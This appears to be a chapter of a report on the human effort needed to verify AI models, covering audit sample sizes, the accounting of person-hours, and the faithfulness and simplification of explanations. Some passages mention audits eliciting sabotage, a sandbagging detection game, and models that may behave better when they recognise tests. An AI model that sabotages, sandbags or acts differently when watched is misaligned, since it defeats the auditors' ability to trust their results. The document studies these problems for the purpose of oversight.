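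Auditors can calculate how many transcripts they need to check to support a claim that a model misbehaves less often than a given rate. If *N* independently chosen transcripts show no violation, the 95 per cent upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/*N*, because (1 − 3/*N*)^*N* is about 5 per cent. This is how the compliance officer's 3,000 clean conversations ruled out a leak rate of one in 1,000.

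A limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 transcripts. Reading them takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each, a plausible time for a conversation longer than a single reply. If readers notice only 80 per cent of violations, they need 30,000/0.8 = 37,500 transcripts, which take 1,250 hours to read.

| Upper limit on violation rate | Transcripts with perfect readers | Hours with perfect readers | Hours if readers catch 80% |
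|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 million | 1.25 million |

A million hours is about 600 years of work for one person. The figures also assume that nobody finds a violation. If someone does and the developer retrains the model, the auditors have to start again, because the old transcripts came from a different model.

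An organiser can plant violations in the pile to measure how many the readers catch. This takes many planted violations, because if readers catch 80 out of 100, their true rate could still be as low as about 72 per cent, which would raise the figure in the second row of the table to nearly 1,400 hours. The planted violations also have to resemble real ones, since readers may miss some kinds every time.

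As with the officer's sample, the transcripts have to resemble actual use. Those from audits usually don't, because auditors choose prompts likely to provoke bad behaviour, which helps them find flaws efficiently. The agent in the two-hour audit elicited sabotage even from models that committed blatant sabotage in less than 1 per cent of tests on ordinary users' coding work. But if its 2,100 transcripts had all been clean, the auditor could not have concluded that the rate in ordinary use was below 3/2,100, or about one in 700. The calculation would also be invalid if a model recognised tests and behaved better during them. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.

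### Why long tasks have estimated times

METR also measures how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks, and uses these times to describe the length of task an AI model can complete. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that it expected to take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The previous version of its collection had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times.

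The main obstacle is probably the labor required. Three attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, and some people would give up or fail. An audit takes even more labor because it may need a whole team. Running the sandbagging game's final round with three blue teams would take up to 720 person-hours and produce only three results.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) compares AI models with professional auditors on parts of a financial audit, but its human times are rough estimates. The researchers could afford to have auditors complete only a limited number of tasks, and the auditors differed in experience, so there is no overall figure for human accuracy. The times also leave out waiting for clients, review by senior staff and later corrections, so they are too short to use for planning a real audit.

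Estimated person-hours can still be useful if readers know they are estimates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) labels each set of tasks to show whether people attempted all of them, the times are approximate or come from a random sample, or nobody was timed. Audit reports could label their person-hours the same way.

### What an audit report should record

Person-hour figures from two audits are comparable only if they include the same kinds of work, and published figures differ a great deal in what they leave out.

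| Work | Human time reported | Left out of that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, final game | Up to 240 person-hours for five models | Preparing and testing methods beforehand |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Up to two hours for five models | Setting up and running the automated agent |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 90 minutes per research project | Waiting for experiments and AI agents, writing reports |
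| METR, review of a risk report | Start and end dates only | No hours given |
| METR, test of safeguards | One person for three weeks | Time spent by Anthropic's staff |
| METR, incident investigation | Three people, six days on site | Any work done elsewhere |

To make its effort comparable, an audit report should include:

- the exact property, the version of the model and the access the auditors had, including any access to training data
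- the hours each person worked and their experience, with separate totals for preparation, investigation, writing and review, and for the developer's own staff
- the time limit as well as the time used, and whether the auditors stopped because they had finished or because time ran out
- the computing used and the work done by AI agents, kept apart from the human hours
- how the auditors chose their transcripts, how many a person actually read, and which planned tests they did not run
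- the level of suspicion at which they would reject a model, and how often they accept flawed models and reject sound ones at that level, with the number and kind of test models behind each rate.

Few auditors could fill in the last item for the model they are auditing. But they could mix a few unlabeled test models, some sound and some flawed, into their ordinary work and report the results over several audits. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one blue team across their two games, which they say is too few to estimate any detection rate.

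## Whether explanations should be judged by their intended reader

Researchers disagree about how much the intended reader should matter when someone judges an explanation. Some hold that an explanation can only be good for a particular person with a particular purpose. The people who audit a model are often not the people who decide whether to use it, and a report that satisfies other specialists can leave a bank's compliance officer unable to reach a decision. Other researchers hold that people approve of so many plausible falsehoods that their approval proves very little. The compliance officer could find a report clear even though it is wrong.

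### One explanation, several readers

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) write in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements. Whether it succeeds depends on what the user needs, already knows and, especially, is trying to do. They list questions that might lead someone to want an explanation, such as "How does it work?", "What did it just do?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" A diagram of the bank's model might answer an engineer's question about how it works without helping the officer find out whether the model leaks account numbers.

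Zhou and Danks (2020) similarly argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that there is no single kind of intelligibility, because people with different interests and goals need different kinds. On this view, a supplier can't certify an explanation as good without specifying who it is for. An officer might use it to reach a correct verdict in nine minutes while a customer fails to reach one in a day, which is why the definition of verification effort specifies a reader.

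Still, an explanation isn't good just because the reader likes it. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish an explanation's *goodness*, which independent researchers judge with a checklist, from *satisfaction*, which is how well users feel they understand the system. They also want researchers to measure how well users actually understand the system and perform with it.

Their own test of a satisfaction questionnaire shows why the extra measurements are needed. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how a cruise control works. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones with sparse or irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, the bad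 explanations had several faults at once, so the test does not show whether the questionnaire would detect a supplier's false explanation that was as full and well organised as a true one.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply the same thinking to research on the inner workings of neural networks. They want researchers to judge this work partly by whether it leads people outside the field to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They say developers need analysis of individual training examples, clinicians need explanations in terms of clinical features, and auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

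A false explanation can also change people's decisions, so Orgad and colleagues do not consider that effect enough. They grade a proposed action by how precisely researchers have specified it and how well they have tested whether it helps. They also call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness", because an accurate explanation may still be unusable.

### Why approval is poor evidence of faithfulness

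Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's real reasoning without asking people to rate it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, one that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give, since an explanation has to be faithful even when the model is wrong.

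Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful because it helps users perform better, and they invent a system to show why. It explains each answer by highlighting words in the text that supposedly influenced the model, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights more than the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In a less extreme, real system, users will still benefit from highlights that merely tend to look more sensible when the model is right, whether or not those highlights are faithful.

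The highlights in the example help users check whether the model's answer is correct, because they change when the answer is wrong. They don't help users check a second property, whether the model relied on the highlighted words. An experimenter who measures only how often users accept wrong answers therefore has evidence only about correctness. At the bank, the officer could use an unfaithful explanation to judge individual replies, but not to judge a claim about how the network suppresses account numbers.

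*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) describes how a field could drift towards convincing explanations without anyone intending it. People understand and trust models more readily when the models match their expectations. If a user's expectations are wrong, explanations that agree with the mistake will at some point score higher in experiments that measure trust or understanding. Suppose the officer believes that models leak only when a customer asks for a number outright. She will easily follow an explanation that shows the model refusing such requests, but an accurate explanation of leaks in translated messages will seem complicated to her. Researchers then copy the methods that scored best, and because journals tend to publish high scores, nobody may notice which features of the explanations produced them.

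Herman proposes splitting the work into two stages. Researchers would first produce the most accurate explanation that a given format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and test it by computer against the model. They would then adapt it for a person, perhaps by cutting the tree to ten levels, and test it with users. Anyone could see how much accuracy the explanation lost in the adaptation.

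If explanations must be strictly faithful, a critic can reject any explanation simpler than the model, because it leaves something out and so will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this problem and call for measures of *how* faithful an explanation is, for particular tasks or regions of the input. The officer needs the measure by region, because an explanation that is faithful for 99.9 per cent of conversations could be wrong about exactly the unusual messages that make the model leak.

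### The maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines when an explanation helps someone who has to decide whether to accept an AI system's advice. Fok and Weld argue that it helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant.

In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI system says only "yes", the person can either trust it or solve the maze alone. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the system found it. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution may take very long but checking a proposed one is quick.

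Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a maze takes five minutes and following a drawn path takes 20 seconds. If the system draws a valid path half the time, a person who checks every path, and solves the maze only when the path fails, spends 170 seconds on average instead of 300. The system saves time as long as more than one in 15 of its paths is valid. A system can therefore be much less accurate than its user and still save time, if its answers are quick to check.

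Fok and Weld point out that a drawn path can only help confirm that a maze has a solution. If the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have one. They also predict that a path to one exit would help little if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

Most explanations that researchers have tested show which features of a case influenced the AI system, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a review. A reader learns something about the system's reasoning but, unlike with the drawn path, still can't tell whether its answer is right. The system may have made a mistake for a sensible-looking reason, or reached the right answer for a bad reason, in which case a careful reader may wrongly reject it.

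To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments and check whether the person and the AI system together did better than either did alone. In 21 comparisons, the pair did not. In three, the pair did, but people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, explanations enabled the pair to do better than either alone, and Fok and Weld classify only these five as helping with verification.

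The pattern is strikingly clean, but Fok and Weld did the classification themselves, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of opinion. Using raters who did not know the results would be a stronger test. The theory's proponents also admit that it is close to a truism, although most researchers had been working on something else. In their later position paper, Orgad and colleagues cite Spillner and others (2025) as suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

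Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases, and say that faithful explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits. For the bank's model, the maze comparison works only for a claim that the model leaks. An auditor who makes that claim can give the officer one message that causes a leak. She can check it by sending the message and reading the reply, whether the auditor found it by careful analysis or by luck. No single message can prove that the model never leaks. If the supplier offers a description of the network's inner workings as the reason to believe that, the description has to be true of the network, so faithfulness matters again.

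### What people prefer and what helps them

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do best with the explanations they prefer. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 meals. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each meal and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the meals, it justified its recommendation with four photographs of meals it classed as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

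The analysis included 102 people. Accuracy was 74 per cent for the 65 who saw recommendations with explanations, 68 per cent for the 19 who saw recommendations alone and 46 per cent for the 18 who had no help. Of the people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists, 65 per cent trusted them more and 68 per cent considered them more helpful.

Participants were better at catching mistakes with the photographs, although they preferred the ingredient lists. When the recommendation was wrong, they rejected it 63 per cent of the time with photographs and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. When it was right, their accuracy was about the same, at 78 and 81 per cent. Because most recommendations were right, overall accuracy hardly differed. An experimenter who had not separated the right recommendations from the wrong ones would have missed the difference and might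 have chosen the ingredient lists because people liked them.

Another 183 people did a task that researchers often use instead, predicting what the AI system would decide. This reversed the preference, with 62 per cent preferring the photographs, though participants' predictions were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting a system forces people to study its explanations, whereas people who have a decision to make can ignore them to save effort. In interviews, 11 more people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations too. So asking the officer to comment as she works in an experiment may make her more careful than she would be at the bank.

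The task covered only single meals, and each person saw three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, came closer to testing people's knowledge of a model by asking 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict its behaviour on new inputs. In one test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again, so any improvement came from the explanations or from seeing the cases twice. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered input. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong decisions by the model,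 so participants could not succeed by simply working out the correct answer.

They tried five methods of explanation on two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Only one of the ten combinations clearly helped. LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method of fitting a simple formula around each prediction, raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, give or take nine. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings on both models, but its estimated improvements in accuracy, four points on film reviews and less than one on incomes, were not distinguishable from zero.

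Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had made its decision. If ratings were a good guide, people should have predicted better after explanations they rated highly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Hase and Bansal stress that finding no evidence that ratings work does not show they are useless. On the income model, the method with the highest average rating also helped most. But even at the top of these ranges, a one-point difference in rating would be little help to the bank in choosing which explanation to buy.

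### Fast verdicts and convincing errors

Checking facts with a language model's help is closer to the officer's task, because the reader has to accept or reject a claim. In Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with a short explanation of why each was true or false, which ChatGPT had generated from the same passages.

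With the passages, people judged 73 per cent of claims correctly and took 2.5 minutes over each. With ChatGPT's explanations, they judged 74 per cent correctly and took one minute over each. However, their accuracy with the explanations depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right, and it was right about only 78 per cent of the claims.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
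|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments by ChatGPT for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people accepted its conclusion 65 per cent of the time and did worse than people with no help. Nearly 60 per cent of their mistakes came from the 22 per cent of claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They would have scored slightly higher by copying ChatGPT's answer every time. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they were not stopping to examine the doubtful ones. Many said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who caught an error often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

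Si and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving people arguments for both sides made them much better at resisting ChatGPT's errors, but less accurate when it was right. People given the passages along with the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than with the passages alone, and were not significantly more accurate. When ChatGPT was wrong, they still accepted its answer 57 per cent of the time. This challenges Fok and Weld's view that an extract from a trusted source is a good way to verify a factual answer. People may not have checked the explanation against the passages even when they could, or the passages may sometimes have lacked the decisive sentence.

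The explanations came from GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would produce more correct verdicts than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. That would help someone checking ordinary facts, but not an officer looking for a rare leak. She is concerned with how often she accepts the explanation when it is wrong, and a more capable model might make its errors more convincing.

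In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a newer language model instructed to argue for or against it. Models arguing for a theory substantially increased belief in it, just as models arguing against one reduced belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as *more* informative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. The models could lie, and participants were conversing rather than checking a set of claims, so the results don't provide an updated figure for false acceptance. They do suggest that better models have not made people's approval a more reliable indicator of truth.

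### Intelligible to whom, in law and in engineering

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check, and the customer asked how the check had worked. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the person affected has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

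"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be clear to a reader without technical training. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a "what if" explanation. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took longest and made the most mistakes when they had to answer "what if" questions themselves, so it makes sense for the company to work out the answers. But the customer then has to trust those answers. If the company invokes trade secrets, the explanation has two readers with very different abilities, because the company must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

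Article 13 of the EU's AI Act names another reader, the *deployer*, meaning the organisation that uses a system. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be correct and complete as well as clear and comprehensible to deployers. These duties have not started yet. A recent amendment (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank's customer-service model probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a model that scored its loan applicants would.

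Article 13 doesn't set an error rate or require a supplier to test whether deployers understand the instructions. A supplier could have its own lawyers decide that a document is comprehensible, even though they are not the intended readers.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the accident. He also complained that safety cases in general had become too long, used obscure language and involved too few of the people who operated the equipment. He recommended making them succinct, accessible and easy to understand. That would help operators notice mistakes, since they know things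 about the aircraft that a contractor may not. But a short, clear document based on the same faulty analysis would have missed the same danger.

### Testing the explanation and then the reader

A bank could require both kinds of test. Engineers would first test faithfulness, without asking anyone's opinion of the explanation. If the explanation identifies the part of the network that suppresses account numbers, they would run the disabling test described earlier on both ordinary and unusual messages. They would also generate the explanation several times, because explanations that change with small random variations are hard to rely on, as Orgad and colleagues note.

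The bank would then test officers on a mixture of sound and leaking models. Some of the leaking models would come with an accurate explanation, and others with a deliberately faulty one, such as a map that omits the route through which the number leaks. Some sound models would also need faulty explanations, because otherwise officers could infer a leak from a fault in the explanation. Another group would judge the same models without explanations, to show whether the explanations help.

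The results combine in a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of leaking models for which the supplier's method produces an explanation that hides the leak. Let *a* be the rate at which officers accept a leaking model with an accurate explanation, and *b* the rate with a faulty one. Then

false acceptance rate = (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*.

Suppose officers accept 2 per cent of leaking models when the explanation is accurate and 70 per cent when it hides the leak. If one explanation in ten hides the leak, officers accept 8.8 per cent of leaking models overall, which is above the bank's limit of 5 per cent. To meet the limit, the supplier has to reduce the share of explanations that hide the leak to about 4.4 per cent. The bank could confirm this at the usual 95 per cent confidence level by testing 67 leaking models and finding that none of the explanations hides the leak. If officers learned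 to be more suspicious and accepted only 35 per cent of the models with faulty explanations, the supplier's method could hide the leak about twice as often and still meet the limit. Calculating the overall rate requires both acceptance rates and the share of explanations that hide the leak, and neither a faithfulness score nor a test of readers supplies all three.

People who think explanations are relative to their readers could object that reaching a verdict is only one purpose of an explanation. The questions that Hoffman and colleagues list include what to do if the system gets something wrong. An officer who correctly approves a model may still need to know this when a customer complains, and the test doesn't measure whether they do. The results also apply only to officers like those who took part, so if the bank wants to give customers the same explanation, it has to repeat the test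 with them.

Jacovi and Goldberg could object that engineers planted the leaks, so the share of explanations that hide a leak may be higher for leaks that occur in real models. Shanklin and colleagues proved that common tests of faithfulness can rank two explanations differently, so a supplier could choose the test that favours its own. The bank can prevent this by naming the test in advance, but it can't be sure it has named the right one. Herman's worry applies again if suppliers use the officers' results to improve their explanations. Suppliers will gradually learn to expose the kinds of leak that officers in the test expect, and their scores will improve even if other leaks stay hidden. Using new faulty cases in every round would slow this down.

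Fok and Weld could object that testing faithfulness is a waste of effort when the reader can check the result directly. The objection holds for a message that makes the model leak, and for a formal proof once a trusted program has checked it and the officer has confirmed that it proves the right claim. It doesn't hold for a description of the network that the officer can't check herself.

An explanation that passes both tests may still not be worth using. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers mostly compare explanation methods with each other, and they want them compared with simpler alternatives. For the claim that the model leaks in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, the officer already has a simpler alternative, which is to read 6,300 conversations in 35 hours. An explanation is worth using for that claim only if it gets her to a verdict within the same error limits in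 under 35 hours, including the time engineers spend testing its faithfulness.

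## What simplifying an explanation saves and costs

A supplier who wants the compliance officer to finish sooner will usually give her something simpler to check. This can save a lot of time, but she may end up checking a different claim. What she loses depends on whether the supplier simplified the explanation, the property, the range of inputs or the model itself.

| What the supplier simplifies | Example at the bank | What the officer saves | What she gives up |
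|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Twenty rules instead of a full map of the network | Reading time | Knowing whether the network always follows the rules |
| The property | No reply contains five consecutive digits of an account number | Reading replies, because a computer can search them | Knowing whether the model spells numbers out in words |
| The range of inputs | Only messages in English | Considering other kinds of message | Knowing whether the model leaks in other languages |
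| The model | A menu of 200 prepared replies | Most of the work, because she can read every possible reply | A service that can answer unusual questions |

### Relying on a simple stand-in

A rule list that predicts the model's output can stand in for the model. The officer checks the list and hopes that her verdict also applies to the model. For a property of single outputs, there is a simple limit on how wrong that verdict can be about the model.

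Let *v* be the share of inputs on which the stand-in violates the property, and *d* the share on which its output differs from the model's. Now take any input on which the model violates the property. If the stand-in gives the same output, it violates the property too, and this happens on at most a share *v* of inputs. If it gives a different output, the input is among the share *d* on which the two disagree. Therefore

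model's violation rate ≤ *v* + *d*.

If a rule list never violates the property and agrees with the model on 99 per cent of inputs, we can conclude only that the model violates the property on at most 1 per cent of inputs. That limit is too weak for a bank that requires at most one violation in 10,000. The model may violate the property far less often than the limit allows, because it may still satisfy the property on most of the inputs where it disagrees with the rule list, but we can't tell this from the agreement rate alone.

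Some properties compare two outputs, such as the claim that a customer's tone never affects what the model reveals. The stand-in can be wrong about either output, so the limit rises to *v* + 2*d*. Claims about the model's inner workings have no such limit, because two programs can produce identical outputs in different ways.

The officer can get a much better limit by reading the disagreements. Suppose the bank also has a model that approves or refuses loans, and its supplier claims that it never refuses anyone whom the bank's policy would accept. She reads a rule list and confirms that the list never refuses such an applicant. A computer then compares the list with the model on 30,000 random applications and finds 300 disagreements. At 20 seconds each, she can read these in 100 minutes, whereas reading all 30,000 decisions would take 167 hours. If none of the disagreements is a wrongful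 refusal, the model has made none in 30,000 decisions, so its rate of wrongful refusals is below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

This method doesn't help with the account-number claim. Two systems rarely word a reply identically, so nearly every reply would count as a disagreement. The computer could instead compare only whether each reply reveals a number, but if it can detect that directly, the officer doesn't need a stand-in.

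### When the inputs change

Both *v* and *d* have to come from inputs like those the model will receive in use. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that a simplified network can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types in the right order. They then simplified the part of each network that determines which earlier brackets it attends to, shortening the lists of numbers compared there to as few as four numbers each. The simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it.

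Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket it scored highest. This version matched the original on new patterns too, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. Using the simplified version to predict the original's performance would therefore have given an overestimate in those cases.

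The researchers also trained networks to complete Java code and simplified one attention head (a component that picks out relevant earlier text) at a time. One head appears to help copy words from earlier in the code. When they simplified that head, the network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of the repeated words that the original had predicted correctly in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. The value of *d* in the limit therefore rose from 25 per cent to as much as 39 per cent. Java code with deeper nesting produced no such gap, so it is hard to know in advance which changes will matter. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying several components at once could make the divergence worse.

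One possible reason is that networks represent some features more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers kept only the two strongest components of a network's internal activity. The network could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard one until they kept at least four components. If the bank's model leaks only when it recognises something unusual, a simplified description might leave out the feature that triggers the leak.

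### Omissions and false statements

An explanation can be simpler because it leaves things out or replaces a complicated truth with something false. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system and *sound* to the extent that each part of it is true. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper.

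The system chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed several of these trees, while the least sound showed a single rule based on one feature, such as how danceable a song was. The most complete explanations listed all 15 listeners whose tastes the system had used and included an overview of the process. The least complete listed five listeners and had no overview.

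People given explanations that were both sound and complete understood the system best, with three of the four highest scores. Those given sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst. Those given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score and thought the explanations were well worth the effort, but they gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness.

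Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users find a full explanation too much work, designers should reduce its soundness before its completeness. This may suit a music service, but it is risky for someone checking a claim, because one false statement about when the model reveals numbers could lead to the wrong verdict. Participants were also poor at identifying what was wrong with their explanations. On a 21-point scale, their ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points. Each group had four or five people, so the results are only suggestive. The study also measured how well people could describe the system, not whether they could judge a claim about it.

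For verification, an explanation that marks the cases it leaves out is safer than one that gets them wrong. Suppose a rule list matches the loan model on 99 per cent of applications and gives no answer for the rest. The limit on violations is no better than if the list were wrong on the rest, but the officer knows which applications to examine. If the list were wrong on them, someone would have to run the model to find them.

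Readers may still fill gaps by guessing. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs.

### Checking a narrower claim

A simpler property can be weaker or stricter than the original. One weaker property is that no reply contains five consecutive digits of an account number. A computer can check this, which takes the officer almost no time, but a model can satisfy it and still spell the number out in words. A stricter property is that the model never writes any digit or number word. A model that satisfies it can't reveal an account number in either form, but it can't give a branch's opening hours either, so the officer would reject many models that never leak. If accepting a leaking model is the worse mistake, the bank should choose the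 stricter property.

Narrowing the range of inputs weakens the officer's conclusion by an amount she can calculate. Suppose 98 per cent of messages are in English, and she has established that at most one English message in 10,000 causes a leak. Any message in another language might cause one, so the overall rate could be just over 2 per cent. The bank could remove this uncertainty by refusing messages in other languages, but someone would then have to check the program that detects the language.

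Verified explanations of image classifiers cover an even narrower range, limited to small changes in one image. Such an explanation is a set of pixels and a proof that the classifier's answer will stay the same if those pixels do, even when all the others change by up to a fixed amount. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all closely resemble the original.

To find the set, a computer tries to remove pixels from it while keeping the proof valid. If it can't complete the proof without a pixel, or runs out of time, the pixel stays in. With large classifiers, this can leave most of the image in the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested a classifier with about 230,000 artificial neurons on handwritten digits. The explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took about four hours each to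 compute. An explanation that covers more than half of an image tells a reader little. The reader can't even conclude that all of these pixels matter, because the computer hadn't found a changed image that gets a different answer for any of them.

As a remedy, the researchers separate the pixels that the computer can show to be important from those it can't decide about. On the same digits, the new explanations averaged 207 important pixels and 249 undecided ones and took about 74 minutes, though these averages come from only three images. In one example, the important pixels suggested how the digit could turn into another.

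Quicker methods choose the pixels by sampling, without proving that those pixels are enough to guarantee the classifier's answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked two such methods and found that at most 25 per cent of the explanations were enough. On one collection of photographs, it was 3 per cent for one method and zero for the other.

### A stand-in that errs on one side

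Bassan and colleagues simplify the network by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each score instead of a single number. This range always contains the original network's score, so the simplification doesn't risk a false guarantee.

The paper's example is a network with three inputs and two possible answers. If two of the inputs are fixed, the original network's score for the winning answer stays between 46 and 55, and its score for the other stays between 15 and 22. In the merged network, these ranges widen to 31–59 and 12–28. They still don't overlap, so the answer can't change in either network. With only one input fixed, the merged network's ranges are 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap. The check is then inconclusive, even though the original network's answer would stay the same.

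The limit for this kind of stand-in no longer includes *d*. Wherever the original network might violate the property, the stand-in's range includes a violation, so the original's violation rate can't exceed the share of inputs on which the stand-in raises an alarm. Some of these alarms are false, which loosens the limit, much as shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees in the work by Gross and colleagues.

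When the merged network can't settle a question, the method splits some of the merged neurons apart and tries again. With a time limit of 100 seconds per handwritten digit, the explanations contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 when the computer used only the original network. Bassan and colleagues follow the common assumption that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. Testing whether they also reduce verification effort would require timing people as they use the smaller and larger explanations to judge a claim about the classifier.

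### Making the model simpler

If the bank uses the rule list itself to decide on loans, there is no separate model whose decisions could differ from the list's. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019) that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, so people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand directly. She also disputes the belief that such models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income.

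The main objection is that simple models can't do everything complex ones can. A bank may lose little by replacing its loan model with a rule list, but no existing rule list can hold a useful conversation with a customer. The officer could read a menu of 200 prepared replies in little more than an hour, but it wouldn't help a customer with an unusual problem.

A bank can also give up only part of what a system can do, as programmers do when they use a typed language. A program called a type checker rules out certain errors before the code runs, such as dividing one piece of text by another. No checker can determine for every program whether a particular line will ever run, so the type checker rejects any program that contains such a division, even if that line would never run. Programmers therefore can't use some correct programs, and they sometimes have to rewrite code to satisfy the checker.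 In return, nobody has to search the remaining programs for this kind of error, and the type labels make the code easier for people to read.

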